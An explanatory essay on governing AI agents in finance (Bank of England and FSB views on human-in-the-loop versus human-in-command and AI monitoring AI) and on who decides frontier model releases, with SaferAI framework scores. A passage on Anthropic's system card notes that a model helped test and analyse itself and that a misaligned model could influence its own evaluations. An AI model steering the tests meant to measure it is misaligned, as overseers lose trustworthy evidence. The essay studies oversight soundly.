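In February 2026, people from the industry told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as AI spread through regulated firms (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). By May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter, seemed to agree, suggesting that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

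Breeden (2026) gave the clearest account of the reasoning in a speech the following month, *Agents of change*, which described a financial system where AI agents trade in markets and complete purchases for consumers. She said existing rules didn't anticipate such agents, and that having a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She thought more sophisticated ways of governing them and holding people accountable might be needed, but didn't say what these should be.

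This argument applies only when there are many actions to approve. That covers the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which may place hundreds of orders, but not the supplier move, which happens once and takes weeks. Even regulators who think it is hopeless to have a person approve every action could still want a person to approve a decision of that size.

The Financial Stability Board published draft guidance for financial firms earlier that June. The guidance defined meaningful oversight as having enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The AI Act's articles on oversight don't mention incentives. The draft suggested rewarding people for the quality of their oversight, and warned against assuming that involving a human makes oversight effective.

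The Financial Stability Board's draft described six forms of oversight. A human in the loop suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous agents, the draft described a "human-in-command", who decides how much freedom an agent gets and sets its limits. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that reviewing agents decision by decision doesn't scale, so other AI systems would increasingly monitor them and alert people to problems. Institutions and individuals would still be accountable.

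One bank in the draft already works partly like this. It processes millions of payments a day, far too many for people to check. An AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. This gives people a manageable number of consequential decisions. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though the fall may have other causes. The draft doesn't report how often the team rejects a rule.

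Another example shows how much can depend on the approver. A commercial bank uses AI to extract figures and draft credit proposals for small businesses, which cut preparation time from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". If accuracy were 85%, about one figure in seven would be wrong. In tests, the system matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud, but human approvers still need time to check the figures, and doing so reduces the time saved.

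The FSB also suggested looking for suspicious patterns, such as reviewers who approve everything or constantly override an agent. This is a sensible way to decide where to investigate, although a pattern alone can't show that a reviewer is careless.

The final guidance, published in October 2026, was stricter about agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The limits Berg set for the purchasing agent, on order size and the cumulative change in a supplier's share, would be such triggers. The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague might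 expect it to ask before doing something strange.

The guidance is voluntary, and firms can adapt its 12 practices to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members still listed having a human in the loop as a way to make AI more transparent and explainable, alongside adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

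Whoever has overall accountability must also be able to intervene. If a bank names an accountable executive who can't limit or stop its AI agents, that person ends up in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Who decides to release an AI model?

An AI company's decision to release its most advanced model is strategic, and it is hard to reverse once others can copy or build on the model. Many companies have published frameworks that describe how they make these decisions.

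At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can demand information and reverse the decision. Under Naumov and Tao's test, a board committee that could have stopped a release shares responsibility for it with the leaders who approved it.

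Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and release decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, received the decision and the safeguards report before the company went ahead. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously and take concerns about the officer to board members.

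*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that fully met a criterion would score 100% on it. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The table shows the results most relevant to who is accountable for a decision.

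| What the framework should describe | Highest score | The other end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| How the company decides whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Two companies scored 10% |
| Who owns each risk | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine scored 25% or less |
| How to escalate and respond to incidents | 75% (NVIDIA) | Five scored 10% or less |
| Who challenges management | 50% (G42, NVIDIA, OpenAI) | Seven scored 10% or less |
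| Oversight by a board risk committee | 90% (Naver, OpenAI) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |

The companies described how they make decisions better than they described who owns the risk or who can object. In the supplier case, this would mean having a clear approval procedure but nobody in Anna Berg's or Tom Reid's role. Much of the companies' wording, such as "may consider", also left them free to choose later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' behaviour when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate, so one company's lower standards could lead another to lower its own.

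If a framework combined the 12 companies' best practices on every criterion, it would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance by adopting practices that others already use. However, the scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

Anthropic's 34% score applies to an older version of its policy, which it has replaced since the study. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces regular public reports on risk.

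### How much of the evidence comes from AI?

The people who decide whether to release an AI model rely on test results, many of which AI systems now help produce. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe automated audits in which one AI model holds many conversations with the new model and another scores the transcripts. People then read some of the transcripts.

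The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that Anthropic's staff used the model itself to find faults in the software that tested it and to analyse results, partly because they were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. The manufacturer has the same problem when it asks a system to review its own ranking, though the stakes there are much lower.

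Some of the evidence still came from people. To judge whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff. None thought it could fully replace one within three months, even with better tools. Unlike the model's own analysis, their opinions were independent of its output, but the group was small and had a stake in the release. The system card doesn't state what share of the evidence AI produced, so a board member reading it couldn't tell how much of the case for release depended on that evidence.

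### Promises and practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on what their frameworks promise, without checking whether they keep those promises. Its scores would therefore be too low for a company that is careful in practice but has a vague framework, and too high for one that ignores a detailed framework.

xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests also exceeded limits that xAI had proposed in a draft framework. When the company published the final version the following month, the limits were gone.

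In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help to someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that its safety policy prescribed for that level of risk. A written threshold can therefore change what a company does, although Anthropic judged for itself whether the model had reached the threshold and whether the protections were sufficient.

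Outside checks could show whether companies do what they promised, but most companies limit them. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were sound. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The law is starting to give these promises more force. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company says only that it "may consider" delaying a release, it is hard to show that it broke its word, so the law could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

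Companies could give better evidence by publishing how often their advisers recommended against a release or asked for changes, and how the leadership responded. Outsiders could then see whether anyone in the process had ever changed a decision.
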